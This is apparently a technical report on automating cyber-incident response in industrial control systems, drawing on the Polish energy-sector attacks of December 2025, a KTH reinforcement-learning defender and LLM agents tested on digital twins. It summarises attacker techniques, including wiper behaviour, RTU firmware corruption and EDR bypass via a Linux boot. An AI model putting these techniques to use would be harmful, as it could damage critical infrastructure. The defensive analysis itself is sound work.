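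Nozomi Networks' *NOZOMI ARC* describes three modes that the customer can choose from. Detection mode reports a malicious file without acting on it. Quarantine mode prevents the file from running and keeps it for analysis. Delete mode removes it immediately.

All three modes deal with files. None of them closes a connection, suspends an account or changes what a PLC does, so a mistake by Arc is unlikely to cut a pump off from its tank-level reading. For the same reason, Arc's blocking does little against an intruder who uses no malicious files.

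Arc can still cause harm if it wrongly flags a library file that the operators' display software needs. In Quarantine mode the display may fail, but somebody can restore the file. In Delete mode the utility needs a backup to restore it, and may not have one for a fifteen-year-old display program. Quarantine mode is therefore the better choice for most control rooms, and Delete mode suits a computer that the utility can rebuild quickly.

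The CyberSecTools directory entry *Nozomi Networks NOZOMI ARC* lists YARA and STIX as Arc's blocking methods. YARA rules describe patterns in files, and STIX is a format for sharing details of known threats. Both work best against a program that somebody has already studied. Arc also uses behavioural rules, but the directory lists them under analysis, not blocking.

Nozomi says that Arc prevents threats "without disrupting OT operations". It gives no measured rate of wrong quarantines, and no outside test seems to be public. The claim is plausible for most files because Arc's scope is narrow, but it would be false if Arc quarantined a file the plant needs.

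### Thirty wind and solar sites

The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, is the main account of the attack of 29 December. The attack came during snowstorms and low temperatures. The attackers asked for no ransom, and CERT Polska compares the attack to arson.

At least 30 wind and solar farms were among the targets. The attackers struck the substations, usually unstaffed, that connect each farm to the grid. A controller there, called a remote terminal unit (RTU), lets the grid operator monitor and command the site remotely. Each site's firewall accepted remote logins from the internet without a second factor, and many devices behind it still had their default passwords.

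The attackers used a different method for each kind of device:

- On most sites' RTUs, made by Hitachi, they installed altered firmware. It had 240 invalid bytes at the point where the program starts, so the controller crashed and restarted endlessly.
- On RTUs made by Mikronika, they logged in with full privileges and ran a command meant to delete every file.
- In two cases they deleted essential files from protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults.
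- They reset the converters that link older serial equipment to the network, changed the passwords and gave the converters an unreachable address.
- On some Windows computers that served as local displays, they ran DynoWiper, a program that destroys files.

The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska says that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, and that even losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

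Displays whose administrator password had been changed survived, although the attackers tried to guess it. The attack was at least partly automated. It went through the devices in order of network address and, if it failed on one, did not continue to the next one in that segment, so a single device with a good password may have protected several others.

### The large heat and power plant

The second target supplied heat to nearly half a million customers. Here the attackers went after the company's Windows network, over which they had obtained administrator rights. They placed DynoWiper on a shared folder and used group policy, which lets administrators change settings on many computers at once, to run it across the network.

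DynoWiper overwrites the beginning of each file and up to 4,096 other places in it, which ruins a large file much faster than overwriting all of it would. The antivirus software did not recognise the program, but the EDR software stopped it with canary files, decoys that raise an alarm as soon as a program starts to change them. DynoWiper had started on more than 100 machines when the EDR software halted the overwriting. The attackers tried again that day with a slightly modified version and failed again.

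The antivirus software had little chance of recognising DynoWiper because the program was so new. The attackers compiled the first version on 26 December, three days before the attack, according to the dates in the program files, which an attacker can forge. CERT Polska wrote a YARA rule for DynoWiper on 31 December, two days after the attack. One of the patterns in the rule is a folder name that the attackers had misspelled. Arc or any other product could use such a rule to find the program only after the attack, whereas detection through canary files required no prior knowledge of DynoWiper.

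The attackers then tried to bypass the EDR. They used a remote console to boot a server into their own small Linux system and overwrote parts of its disks. Security software installed under Windows doesn't run when the machine boots another operating system. CERT Polska's statement that the EDR "blocked the attack" is true of the wiper, but CERT Polska also found traces of permanent destruction on disks attached to one server. It doesn't say how many files were lost before the block took effect, or name the EDR product.

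*Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the attacks did not interrupt heat supply. The wiper attacked data on the plant's internal network, and there is no evidence on whether the boilers would have stopped if it had succeeded, so the EDR should not be credited with maintaining the heat supply.

At the manufacturer, which the attackers targeted opportunistically, they spread a different wiper by the same route. CERT Polska believes a language model wrote much of it. The report doesn't mention what the wiper destroyed or whether the company had EDR.

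### A smaller plant, seven months later

In August 2026 CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* revealed another target, a heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 residents. At about 7:00 a.m. the attackers switched Siemens PLCs at the plant to STOP mode, which stops their control programs, and set a password so that the operators could not restart them. A steam turbine and the process water treatment system shut down. From about 7:30 the operators reset the PLCs and reloaded the control programs from backups, while the attackers were still in the network. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

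The attackers reached the heat and power plant through a wind farm. From the farm's firewall they got into its cellular router, and from there into a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with its sites. The network's configuration allowed any device on it to contact any other, including a controller at the plant with a built-in modem and a default password. The attackers entered the plant through this controller, and at the end of the attack they damaged it so badly that CERT Polska could recover no data from it, even in a laboratory.

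Maintenance was under way that morning, and the plant's staff at first assumed a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. They reported the event only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other sites.

| Site | What the attackers hit | Protective software | Outcome | Power or heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | RTUs, relays, converters, some Windows displays | None reported | Devices disabled, remote control lost | Generation continued |
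| Large heat and power plant | Windows computers, server disks | EDR on the computers | Wiper halted on over 100 machines, some server data destroyed | Uninterrupted, according to Paganini |
| Smaller heat and power plant | PLCs, converters, network switches | None reported | Turbine and water treatment stopped briefly | No loss to customers |
| Manufacturer | Windows computers | Not reported | Not reported | Not applicable |

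Investigators disagree about who carried out the attack. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure overlapped with that of the group Static Tundra, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as linked to Russia's security service, the FSB. The security companies ESET and Dragos had attributed the activity, with moderate confidence, to a different group.

### Why a blocked wiper says little about controllers

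The case of the large plant is strong evidence for automatically stopping a program that alters decoy files. The program was destroying files on more than 100 computers at once, in the week between Christmas and New Year, and no analyst could have approved a separate block for each machine in time. The evidence was also unusually clear, because a harmless program has almost no reason to alter a decoy file. An alteration therefore has a very high likelihood ratio, although a badly configured backup or encryption tool might occasionally cause one. In addition, the software only had to stop a program that nobody at the plant needed.

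Cutting a controller's traffic differs in each of these respects. At the smaller plant, the hostile commands reached the PLCs during maintenance, when a contractor might also have stopped a controller. The staff who knew the plant best drew the wrong conclusion at first, and software with access to the maintenance calendar could have done the same. The traffic also carries readings and commands that the process uses. If software mistakes a backup job for a wiper and blocks it, the backup fails to run, but the consequence of wrongly blocking a PLC's traffic depends on how that PLC handles a missing value.

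Nobody tried this in Poland. The closest thing to a test was at the wind and solar farms, where the attackers cut off remote control and generation continued. This suggests that a grid operator could cut its control link to a suspicious farm without losing the farm's power, at least for a while. The evidence doesn't extend to cutting the connection between two PLCs that run a turbine together.

At the smaller plant, one connection would have been worth cutting. The controller with the modem was there to communicate with the grid operator, but it could also reach the SCADA system and the PLCs that ran the plant. On 21 December it began scanning the plant's network for industrial equipment. A firewall block between that controller and the rest of the plant might have ended the intrusion, though the grid operator would have lost some data. CERT Polska now recommends allowing only the connections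 that such a gateway needs and monitoring the traffic for anything else.

That block would not have had to be automatic, because the scan came eight days before the damage, which left enough time to respond by phone. The plant had no person or software to notice the scan.

### The dispute over automatic remediation

Advocates of more automation can also cite the Polish attack. The EDR at the large plant had detected a probable theft of passwords from a computer's memory months before the wiper ran. Shortly after the theft, the intruder forged a login ticket, and in July copied the company's entire account database. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that this intruder also carried out the December attack. If the intruder was the same, automatically suspending the stolen accounts in the spring might have prevented the attack on the company without touching a controller.

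The usual argument for automatic containment is speed. Justin Chin of Ping Identity, which sells login and access software, told a conference in Arlington, Virginia, on 2 December that traditional security controls respond at human speed, while attackers with stolen access probe applications faster than defenders can react, according to MeriTalk. Microsoft also argues that automation helps small businesses that lack security expertise. The same argument applies to many water utilities, although a utility without security staff may also have nobody who can tell when the software has made a mistake.

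At the same conference, Walid Dimachkie of Appgate, which also sells access controls, objected to letting the software act alone in OT. "You cannot allow remediation to happen by itself", he said, because it could affect the clean water going to a military base. Many in the field would at least partly agree. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security* reports that US agencies consider IT-centred methods unsuitable for direct use in OT. Even Nozomi's product chief, Andrea Carcano, says that traditional IT security automation isn't "safe or viable" there. Help Net Security's *Nozomi Networks enhances OT security with latest Arc release* quotes him in an announcement of automated blocking for OT, which Nozomi plans to extend to the rest of its platform.

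Carcano and Dimachkie seem to be talking about different actions. Carcano is selling the removal of a malicious file from a computer, while Dimachkie is worried about interrupting the water supply. In the same talk, Dimachkie recommends that agencies route every contractor's session through an intermediary and keep the ability to end it immediately. He evidently accepts disconnecting a session quickly at the boundary, as long as a person does it.

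Taken literally, his rule is too strict. It would have forbidden the canary block at the large Polish plant if the computers had been operator displays, and the wiper might have finished before a person approved the block. But for anything that carries readings or commands to a running process, neither Microsoft's figures nor the Polish case is a good reason to overrule him, because that evidence comes from ordinary computers and the worst mistakes would happen on process equipment.

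Chin suggests running an access gateway, his own kind of product, in monitoring-only mode at first and tightening its rules gradually. Arc's Detection mode allows the same trial, which would be a sensible way to find out more. For three months it would list the files it flags as malicious, and the control engineer could check each one against the software the plant uses. If the list included a file that the operators' display needs, the engineer could find out before the screen went blank.

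## A trained response agent on an emulated water plant: the KTH experiment

Researchers at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm have trained a response agent to make decisions that neither Defender nor Arc has to make, such as whether to restart a controller while it is running a pump. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) describes how the agent watches the traffic in a small emulated water plant and estimates how far an intruder has got. Every 30 seconds it either waits or resets part of the plant. The agent learned its rule for selecting resets by trial and error against simulated attackers, and no person approves the resets.

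DARPA, the US defence research agency, helped fund the work. Unlike most of the companies whose figures appear above, the researchers have published their code, so others can repeat the experiment.

### Three supervisory hosts, two PLCs and two tanks

The plant exists only as software. Each machine is a container, an isolated environment that behaves on the network like a separate computer. Office clients are on an enterprise network. Below it, a supervisory network holds two operator displays and an engineering workstation, and a control network holds two PLCs, each of which runs one water tank. Any of the three supervisory hosts can command both tanks. All three have weak passwords, and the workstation also has a file-sharing flaw known since 2017.

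The attacker starts in the enterprise network and must take five steps to disturb a tank: scan the supervisory network, scan one host, break into it, inspect it to learn how it controls the PLCs, and tamper with the tank's control. Each step takes one 30-second period, so the fastest attack takes two and a half minutes, too little time for an engineer asleep at home to respond. But Le and Stadler chose this pace for their model, so it isn't evidence of how fast real intruders move.

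The experiment used three attackers. The opportunistic one takes the shortest path to a tank, the explorative one surveys the hosts before attacking anything, and the adaptive one avoids whatever the defender has recently reset.

A passive sensor gives the agent six packet counts for each period:

- one count for all traffic between the subnets;
- three counts for traffic between each supervisory host and the enterprise network;
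- two counts for traffic between each PLC and the supervisory network.

Office clients, routine polling of the PLCs and engineering work also produce packets, so a high count may only mean that an engineer is busy. The six numbers do not include tank levels, logins or the content of commands.

The agent has seven possible actions. It can wait, reset one of the three hosts, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset every host in the supervisory and control networks at once. A reset reboots the machine, renews its passwords and changes its network address. This removes the attacker, but it can also interrupt the process. The agent cannot take milder actions, such as closing one connection or suspending one account, which the invented water utility would approve first.

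### The decision problem and its costs

Le and Stadler describe the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for acting on incomplete information. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the current actions, and not on how the system got there. The model has these parts:

- The hidden state, *s*, is what the defender would like to know. Each host is undiscovered, discovered, scanned, exploited or inspected, and each tank process is normal or corrupted. The state also includes the attacker's last action, which can take 15 values. That makes 5³ × 2² × 15 = 7,500 states.
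- The action, *d*, is one of the seven choices.
- The observation, *o*, is the set of six packet counts.
- *T*(*s′* | *s*, *d*) is the probability that the plant moves from state *s* to state *s′* after action *d*.
- *Z*(*o* | *s′*, *d*) is the probability of seeing the counts *o* in the new state.
- The cost, *C*(*s*, *d*), is what the defender pays in each period.

The best strategy has the lowest expected total cost over 100 periods, or fifty minutes. Le and Stadler set the costs as follows:

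| Condition or action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Host undiscovered or discovered | 0 |
| Host scanned | 0.2 per period |
| Host exploited | 1.5 per period |
| Host inspected | 3.5 per period |
| Tank process corrupted | 10 per period |
| Reset of one host | 2 |
| Reset of one tank process | 3 |
| Reset of everything | 12 |

The researchers chose these values by judgement, and they don't represent money or litres of water. They make early action worthwhile because leaving a host exploited for two periods carries a total penalty of 3, while resetting it carries a penalty of 2.

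These costs can also favour constant resets over doing nothing. If the attacker takes the shortest path to one tank and stops there, and nobody responds, the total cost over the fifty minutes is about 1,290. Resetting everything every 30 seconds would cost less, 1,200, even though a plant that reboots all its controllers twice a minute couldn't supply anyone. The cost of a reset doesn't depend on how full the tank is or how long the interruption lasts, so an agent trained on these costs has no reason to wait for a safer moment.

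### Updating a belief

Since the agent can't observe the state, it keeps a belief, *b*(*s*), which is a probability for every possible state. After each period it updates the belief:

*b*new(*s′*) = *Z*(*o* | *s′*, *d*) × Σ [*T*(*s′* | *s*, *d*) × *b*old(*s*)] ÷ *η*

The sum over all the old states predicts which state the plant has probably moved to. *Z* then corrects this prediction using the new packet counts, and *η* scales the results so that they add up to 1.

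This example, with illustrative figures, shows how this works for one host that is either clean or exploited. The agent starts with a 20% belief that the host is exploited. A clean host becomes exploited in 5% of periods, and an exploited one stays exploited if the agent waits. Traffic is busy in 60% of periods when the host is exploited and in 10% when it is clean. The agent waits, and the next count shows busy traffic.

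- Prediction: 20% + (80% × 5%) = 24% exploited, 76% clean.
- Correction: 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144 for exploited, and 0.76 × 0.1 = 0.076 for clean.
- Scaling: 0.144 ÷ (0.144 + 0.076) = 65% exploited.

If the next period is quiet, the same steps lower the belief to 48%, so one quiet period is far from enough to clear the host. The score for a single login in the Monterrey discussion did not take earlier observations into account.

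With 7,500 states, the sum needs about 56 million products for every update, which is too slow to repeat through millions of training periods. Le and Stadler therefore use a particle filter, which replaces the full list of probabilities with 500 particles, each a guess at the plant's complete state. The share of particles in a state serves as its probability.

In the two-state example, 100 of the 500 particles start as exploited and 400 as clean. The filter moves each particle forward with the model, and about 20 clean ones become exploited, which leaves 120 exploited and 380 clean. It then weights each particle by the probability of busy traffic in that particle's state. The exploited particles get a total weight of 120 × 0.6 = 72 and the clean ones 380 × 0.1 = 38. Finally, the filter draws 500 new particles in proportion to those weights, about 327 exploited (again 65%) and 173 clean.

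*Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Le and Stadler, 2025), describes a variant of the filter without weights. This variant runs each guess through a simulator and keeps it only if the simulated observation matches the real one.

The estimate approaches the exact belief as the number of particles grows. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2025) also uses this standard result for office networks. Five hundred particles are enough to estimate a probability of 65% with a sampling error of about two percentage points, but they represent rare states poorly. If a state has a true probability of one in a thousand, there is a 61% chance that no particle is in it. This matters little in a fifty-minute test that begins with a known clean plant and an active attacker, but at a real utility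 the probability of an intrusion is low nearly all the time.

### Fourteen days of traffic instead of 95 years

The update needs *Z*, the probability of each set of counts in each situation. Le and Stadler measured *Z* rather than assuming it, by repeatedly attacking the emulated plant and recording 40,000 periods of 30 seconds, about 14 days in total. This is one of the experiment's main strengths, because much of the earlier work either let the defender see the attacker's progress or did not explain how a real plant could supply the observations.

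It was still far too little data for the full model. The 7,500 states and seven actions make 52,500 combinations, and the researchers assumed that each would need about 2,000 observations. That comes to roughly 100 million periods, or 95 years. Running a thousand copies of the emulation in parallel could cut this to about five weeks. But a fourth supervisory host would multiply the number of states by six, so this approach soon becomes impractical as hosts are added.

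Le and Stadler simplified the model so that packet counts depend only on what the attacker is doing in the current period. An exploited host that the attacker leaves idle therefore has the same expected traffic as a clean one, as does a corrupted tank once the tampering ends. The agent can infer the corruption only from the steps that probably led to it, whereas an operator could check the tank level.

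### Training and results

The researchers trained the agent with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives the resulting penalties and gradually changes its behaviour to reduce them. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the neural network that chooses the actions, but limits how much those choices can change in one update. They trained the agent in a fast simulation that draws packet counts from the measured distributions. One run covered 50,000 episodes, or five million periods, which would have taken almost five years in the emulated plant. The strategies converged in about an hour on a laptop processor.

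| Defender | What it acts on | Learned? |
|---|---|---|
| BF-PPO | Belief from 500 particles | Yes |
| 1-Obs-PPO | Latest six counts | Yes |
| 4-Obs-PPO | Last four sets of counts | Yes |
| MDP-PPO | The true state, which no real defender can see | Yes |
| Threshold rule | Belief, compared with fixed limits | No |

BF-PPO, the agent with the particle filter, had lower costs against all three attackers than either agent that used raw counts, and it came close to MDP-PPO. Using four periods of raw counts tended to give worse results than using one. BF-PPO did less well in the emulation than in simulation, as one would expect of a strategy trained on a simplified model.

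Le and Stadler publish these costs only as charts, so it is hard to say exactly how close they are. Their learning curves use a logarithmic scale, on which a gap of 0.1 means a difference of about 10% in cost. The emulation results are based on 20 episodes for each defender and attacker.

The 2025 paper reports scores for CAGE-2, a simulated office network of 11 hosts, where closer to zero is better. Over 100 steps against an attacker who explores the network, an earlier version of BF-PPO averaged −11.56, while CARDIFF, then the top method on the benchmark's leaderboard, averaged −16.6. Against an attacker who goes straight for the target, the averages were −12.82 and −13.76 respectively, a gap small enough to be partly chance. These results make it more believable that belief tracking is useful in general, but they don't show how well it would protect water tanks.

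A total cost also doesn't show how the defender incurred it. A strategy that resets too often may have the same total as one that lets the attacker in. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) proposes a more informative test, again in a simulator. It sets separate budgets for downtime and for responses to false positives, and a strategy that exceeds any budget fails the episode, however well it did on security. A plant manager would want the KTH results reported against separate budgets like these.

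The manager would also want to know what the agent does when nobody is attacking, which is nearly all the time. Every evaluation episode that Le and Stadler describe includes an attacker, so the results don't show how often the agent would reset a healthy plant.

### Is the learned strategy better than a threshold?

The threshold rule uses the same kind of belief but needs no training. For each host, it multiplies the probability of each stage of attack by that stage's cost and adds up the results. A host that is 20% likely to be scanned, 50% exploited and 30% inspected gets

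(0.2 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 1.5) + (0.3 × 3.5) = 1.84

The rule does the same for the tank processes. If any process scores above its limit, the rule resets the one with the highest score. Otherwise, it checks the hosts. Le and Stadler derive the limits from the reset costs. If the limit for a host equals its reset cost of 2, the rule does not reset the host in this example.

In simulation, BF-PPO consistently had lower costs than this rule. The researchers don't report the threshold rule's results in the emulation.

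The rule may have been a weak baseline, though. With a limit of 2, it would never reset a host that was certainly exploited but not yet inspected, because such a host scores only 1.5. The score covers only one period, while the attacker stays for many and goes on to the tanks. The learned strategy takes the effects of those later periods into account. A rule that counted two periods would score the exploited host at 3 and reset it.

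That change would take a minute and might close part of the gap. A stricter test of learning would compare BF-PPO with a threshold rule tuned in the same simulator. Another useful comparison would be a full reset every two minutes, with no detection. Against the opportunistic attacker, the cost of this would be at most about 340, since the attacker would never have time to inspect a host. Without such comparisons, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the neural network and how much from having a belief and acting early.

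A utility could reasonably prefer the rule even if it cost somewhat more, because an engineer can check the rule before approving it, as with any fixed automation, but can't check the neural network that way.

### Attackers the model leaves out

Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, qualifies BF-PPO's good result by pointing out that the agent updates its guesses using a model of how the attacker behaves, which determines how the particles move forward. The threshold rule relies on the same model.

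Small errors in the model of the attacker may not matter much. *A Likelihood Ratio Detector for Identifying Within-Perimeter Computer Network Attacks* (2016) tested a detector that also depends on such a model, and added random errors of 10%, 20% and 30% to the attacker's assumed rate of activity. The detector still did better than one that only looked for unusual traffic.

An attack path missing from the model is a more serious problem. In the KTH model, a host can become exploited only after the attacker has discovered and scanned it. An intruder who already has a valid password and the right address, as many real ones do, can log in without scanning anything. The model gives that move a probability of zero, and because the update multiplies by that probability, no packet count can raise it. The agent might still respond by luck if the traffic resembled a scan.

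The model also assumes that a reset always removes the attacker, so the agent's belief that the host is compromised immediately falls to zero. If the intruder has hidden something that survives a reboot, the agent starts again wrongly certain that the host is clean.

Le and Stadler say they did not study whether their model works for other attacks, configurations or plants. A larger simulation by researchers at Stanford and Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that led the development of MOSAICS, offers some encouraging evidence. In *Autonomous Attack Mitigation for Industrial Control Systems*, Mern, Hatch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to protect 50 PLCs and 33 other computers against attacks that unfold over months. It defended more of the network than a fully automated playbook, with less disruptive actions. It also coped better than the playbooks when the researchers changed the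 attacker's behaviour after training. This is the right way to test whether an agent can handle attacks it wasn't trained on, but the attackers, alerts and PLCs were all simulated.

### Resetting a process that is running

The largest omission is operational safety. Le and Stadler plan to include safety constraints when they test the method on an industrial testbed with a partner.

A higher penalty for dangerous resets would not be enough, because training minimises the average penalty and the agent may accept a rare disaster in return for many small reductions. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that standard methods do not guarantee that a process stays within its limits. Industrial processes typically need that guarantee at every step, both during training and in use. Le and Stadler train the agent in a simulation, which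 avoids danger during training but not in use.

One way to deal with it is to let a separate check veto the agent's choice. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) does this for a defence that keeps changing network addresses so that an attacker's map of the plant goes out of date. Changing an address can interrupt commands to the equipment, as can any KTH reset. BALLAST uses a learned model of the plant to predict how each change would affect tank levels and water acidity, and rejects any change that would take them outside their alarm limits. It also lets messages in progress finish before it withdraws the old address, whereas a reboot cuts them off.

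In 50 runs based on SWaT, a water treatment testbed, BALLAST caused no violations of the limits. A comparable learning agent without the safety veto caused five, and a simpler threshold-triggered scheme caused one. With only 50 runs, BALLAST's true violation rate could still be as high as 5.8%. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues were also testing their own design, and the veto's reliability depends on how accurate its model of the plant is.

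A small utility could start with a cruder veto that forbids any reset of the pump's PLC when the tank is below 3 metres or the pump is in manual mode, regardless of the agent's belief. The playbook for the vendor's connection already checks the tank level and the pump's mode, so the engineer would only need to approve the list of forbidden resets.

### Belief tracking without autonomous action

Pogorelec suggests that the most transferable part of the experiment is the belief, the estimated probability that each host is compromised, because a console can show it without reinforcement learning. This seems right, since a duty engineer who sees the figure for a workstation rise from 20% to 65% in a minute knows where to look first. The engineer can also consider information that the six counts leave out, such as the tank level or whether a contractor is using the workstation.

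The console would still depend on the model of the attacker and on traffic staying as it was when measured. Suppose a new backup job makes clean hosts busy in 30% of periods instead of 10%. The same busy period should then raise the belief to only 39%, but the console will show 65% until somebody measures the traffic again. Under the invented utility's earlier thresholds, cutting the SCADA server off from every PLC, the most disruptive action on the list, is justified above 43%, so the outdated figure would wrongly justify it. Closing the vendor's connection needs only 2%, so either figure would justify it.

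## Language-model agents that plan a response and test it first

The KTH agent uses only packet counts. A language model can read alerts and logs, including the name of a malicious program and the address it contacts, and write a response for that particular network, but the response can be convincing and still be wrong. Two related systems from 2026 try to catch such mistakes by checking each action first. In one, the language model predicts the action's outcome, while the other runs the action on a working copy of the network.

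### Planning from logs alone

Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, fine-tuned a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Fine-tuning here means continuing the model's training on 50,000 examples of the task. Each example contains a description of an incident, a question about how far the recovery has progressed, and the correct answer with the reasoning behind it.

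The answer consists of six yes-or-no entries: whether the attack has been contained, its extent established, the evidence preserved, the intruder removed, the weakness fixed and the service restored. On 17,600 examples kept out of the training, the model got all six right 98% of the time.

The agent then plans one action at a time:

1. It guesses the attacker's tactics from the logs.
2. It proposes three possible actions.
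3. For each action, it predicts the next alerts and the next state of the recovery, then continues the imagined recovery to the end. It does this three times per action.
4. It picks the action with the shortest average recovery.
5. After the action, it compares the predicted alerts with the real ones. If they differ a lot, GPT-5.2, a larger model from OpenAI, suggests different tactics and the agent plans again.

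For example, if the agent assumes the intruder is stealing data, it predicts alerts about outbound transfers. A burst of alerts about password guessing would show that the assumption was wrong.

This is the same kind of partially observable decision problem that the KTH researchers solved, but here the predictions come from the language model instead of 14 days of measured traffic. This saves a great deal of work, but nobody has checked the predictions against the network in question. Gao and colleagues scored the predicted alerts on a scale where 1 is perfect. The scores were between 0.74 and 0.88 for four common kinds of attack, but only 0.57 for normal activity, which is far more common at a utility.

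The test used incidents from four public collections of IT logs, covering malware, web attacks and multi-stage intrusions on Windows and Linux machines. The agent's plans took up to 23% less time than those of three general-purpose models, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The agent and the three models all failed about equally often.

The 23% refers to assigned units of time, not minutes. Nobody carried out the plans. GPT-5.2 compared them with reference responses, counting each action as one unit, an unnecessary action as two, and a plan that never reached full recovery as 20. Disconnecting a server therefore counted the same as rebuilding it. The result means that the fine-tuned agent wasted fewer steps, as judged by a model that was also used inside the agent. Removing the fine-tuning or the look-ahead made the results clearly worse. Removing the step that revises the guess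 about the attack made less difference, perhaps because most of the test incidents needed only about five actions.

A plan of that length took 20 minutes to produce on one data-centre graphics processor, longer than the fastest reported move from the perimeter to the control zone in the Booz Allen tests.

One of the reference responses shows how closely the data are tied to offices. Ransomware has infected a Windows XP server. The responders unplug its network cable, block the address it contacts, copy the disk as evidence, wipe it, upgrade every server to a modern operating system, and restore the data. This is good advice for an office, but at a utility whose fifteen-year-old display program runs only on Windows XP, following it would blank the operators' displays and then remove the system they depend on.

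### From alert to command on a copy of the network

Gao, Chen and Li (2026), in *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference*, replaced much of the imagined recovery with a digital twin, a virtual copy of the affected system. The twin reproduces an enterprise network of about 33 components in several subnets. An intruder can move further into the network through machines that connect two subnets.

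The system has three layers. The top layer works out what the attacker did, the middle one decides which machine to recover first, and the bottom one finds the commands. In the hardest of the three test scenarios, labelled "expert", the attacker exploits a file server at the edge of the network, then a web application and another vulnerable service, and finally a second file server deep inside. Such an incident would pass through the system as follows, with illustrative commands:

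1. Attack guess: the inference agent, a fine-tuned DeepSeek model, reads the alerts, logs and service measurements. It writes a list of attack steps, each with a target machine.
2. Replay: the twin carries out those steps on the copied machines. The system compares the effects with the real observations, including the affected hosts, the intruder's privileges, signs of backdoors and which machines can reach which. If they disagree, the inference agent may revise its list once.
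3. Order of recovery: a planner starts with the machines most likely to be compromised and simulates different orders for the top three. It puts the edge file server first.
4. Proposals: the planning agent suggests two actions for that server, such as isolating it or blocking file sharing from outside. It continues each proposal to full recovery in two different ways.
5. Translation: the execution agent, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, turns each action into commands, and adds further commands to verify the result. A new firewall rule might come with a connection attempt that ought to fail.
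6. Test: software checks that the files, services and network paths in the commands exist, and the twin then runs them. One failure anywhere in the imagined recovery rules the proposal out. If both proposals fail, the system does nothing.
7. Pre-authorisation check, absent from the published system: separate software compares the exact commands, their target and the plant's current state with the signed permission. It lets the commands through or rings the duty engineer.
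8. Execution: the commands for the quickest surviving proposal run, and the planning agent receives the result. In the published tests they ran only in the twin. At a utility, this is where they would reach the live network.

The permission check belongs immediately before execution because conditions can change while the system is planning, such as when a tank drains or a contractor logs in. Running the check after the fourth step as well would avoid testing forbidden actions on the digital twin.

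The rule for the order of recovery would also need to change in OT, because it gives all machines equal weight. It multiplies the time one machine needs by the number of other machines left waiting. Suppose a print server needs two minutes and a SCADA server needs ten. Recovering the SCADA server first scores 10 and recovering the print server first scores 2, so the rule puts the print server first. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) describes an earlier version with five servers in which important machines could count for more, which would suit a utility better.

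### Results on the 33-component testbed

| Scenario | Main attack methods | Full recovery: twin-based system | Full recovery: best general model | Planning | Running the commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Easily guessed passwords, a web-server flaw | 90% | 72% | 80 minutes | 44 seconds |
| Experienced | A file-sharing flaw, guessed passwords, a database attack | 88% | 67% | 103 minutes | 138 seconds |
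| Expert | Two file-server attacks with a database attack and another exploit between them | 86% | 60% | 107 minutes | 144 seconds |

The general models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. They planned faster than the twin-based system, in 28 to 90 minutes, but recovered the network less often and took seven to fifteen actions per machine, compared with its usual six. In the expert scenario, Claude's commands ran in 145 seconds, leaving the twin-based system with almost no advantage in execution time.

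These high success rates were measured in the same twin that filtered the actions. A recovery counted as a success if the planned sequence completed all six stages and its commands passed in the twin, so an action that works in the twin but fails on the real system would still count. Gao and colleagues also don't give the number of recovery trials, so it is hard to tell how much the percentages might vary.

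The attack guesses were less reliable than the recoveries. The researchers asked for 20 guesses from the same evidence in each scenario. After the revision, a real attack step appeared on average in 60% of the guesses in the novice scenario, 87% in the experienced one and 100% in the expert one. The novice and experienced averages were 50% and 76% before the revision, so the replay helped. The system recovered the network in 90% of the novice trials even though its guesses missed two-fifths of the attack on average. A thorough clean-up may not need a complete history of the attack, or the test may not have detected everything left behind.

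Planning time is the larger obstacle, because 80 minutes is five times as long as the 16-minute passage in the Booz Allen run. The planner also assumes that a clean machine stays clean while it works, but a real intruder would keep spreading. The system therefore makes most sense for cleaning up after a prepared block has stopped the intruder, when the work doesn't have to be finished within minutes.

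### Pressure, temperature and wear

Testing a response on a copy of an enterprise network can show, for example, whether the firewall accepts the new rule, whether the old session ends, and whether the clerk can still log in afterwards. This is much better than relying on the model's predictions. The results hold as long as the copy matches the original, but a copy would miss a change like the contractor's temporary radio route at the invented utility.

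None of the observations that Gao and colleagues compare is a physical quantity. For the pumping station, that leaves gaps:

| Response | What a network copy could confirm | What it could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the pump's PLC | The PLC answers again and the SCADA server receives readings | Whether the sudden stop sends a damaging pressure surge through the main |
| Stop and start the pump several times | The PLC accepts every command | How hot the motor gets, and how much each start wears it |
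| Isolate the SCADA server | Hostile commands no longer reach the PLCs | Whether the tank overflows while the operators can't see it |

Even the first column holds only if the copy includes a PLC that behaves like the real one. A virtual office server can be nearly identical to the original, but a PLC from fifteen years ago may have no virtual version. Timing can also differ, because a container restarts in seconds while a large valve may take a minute to close.

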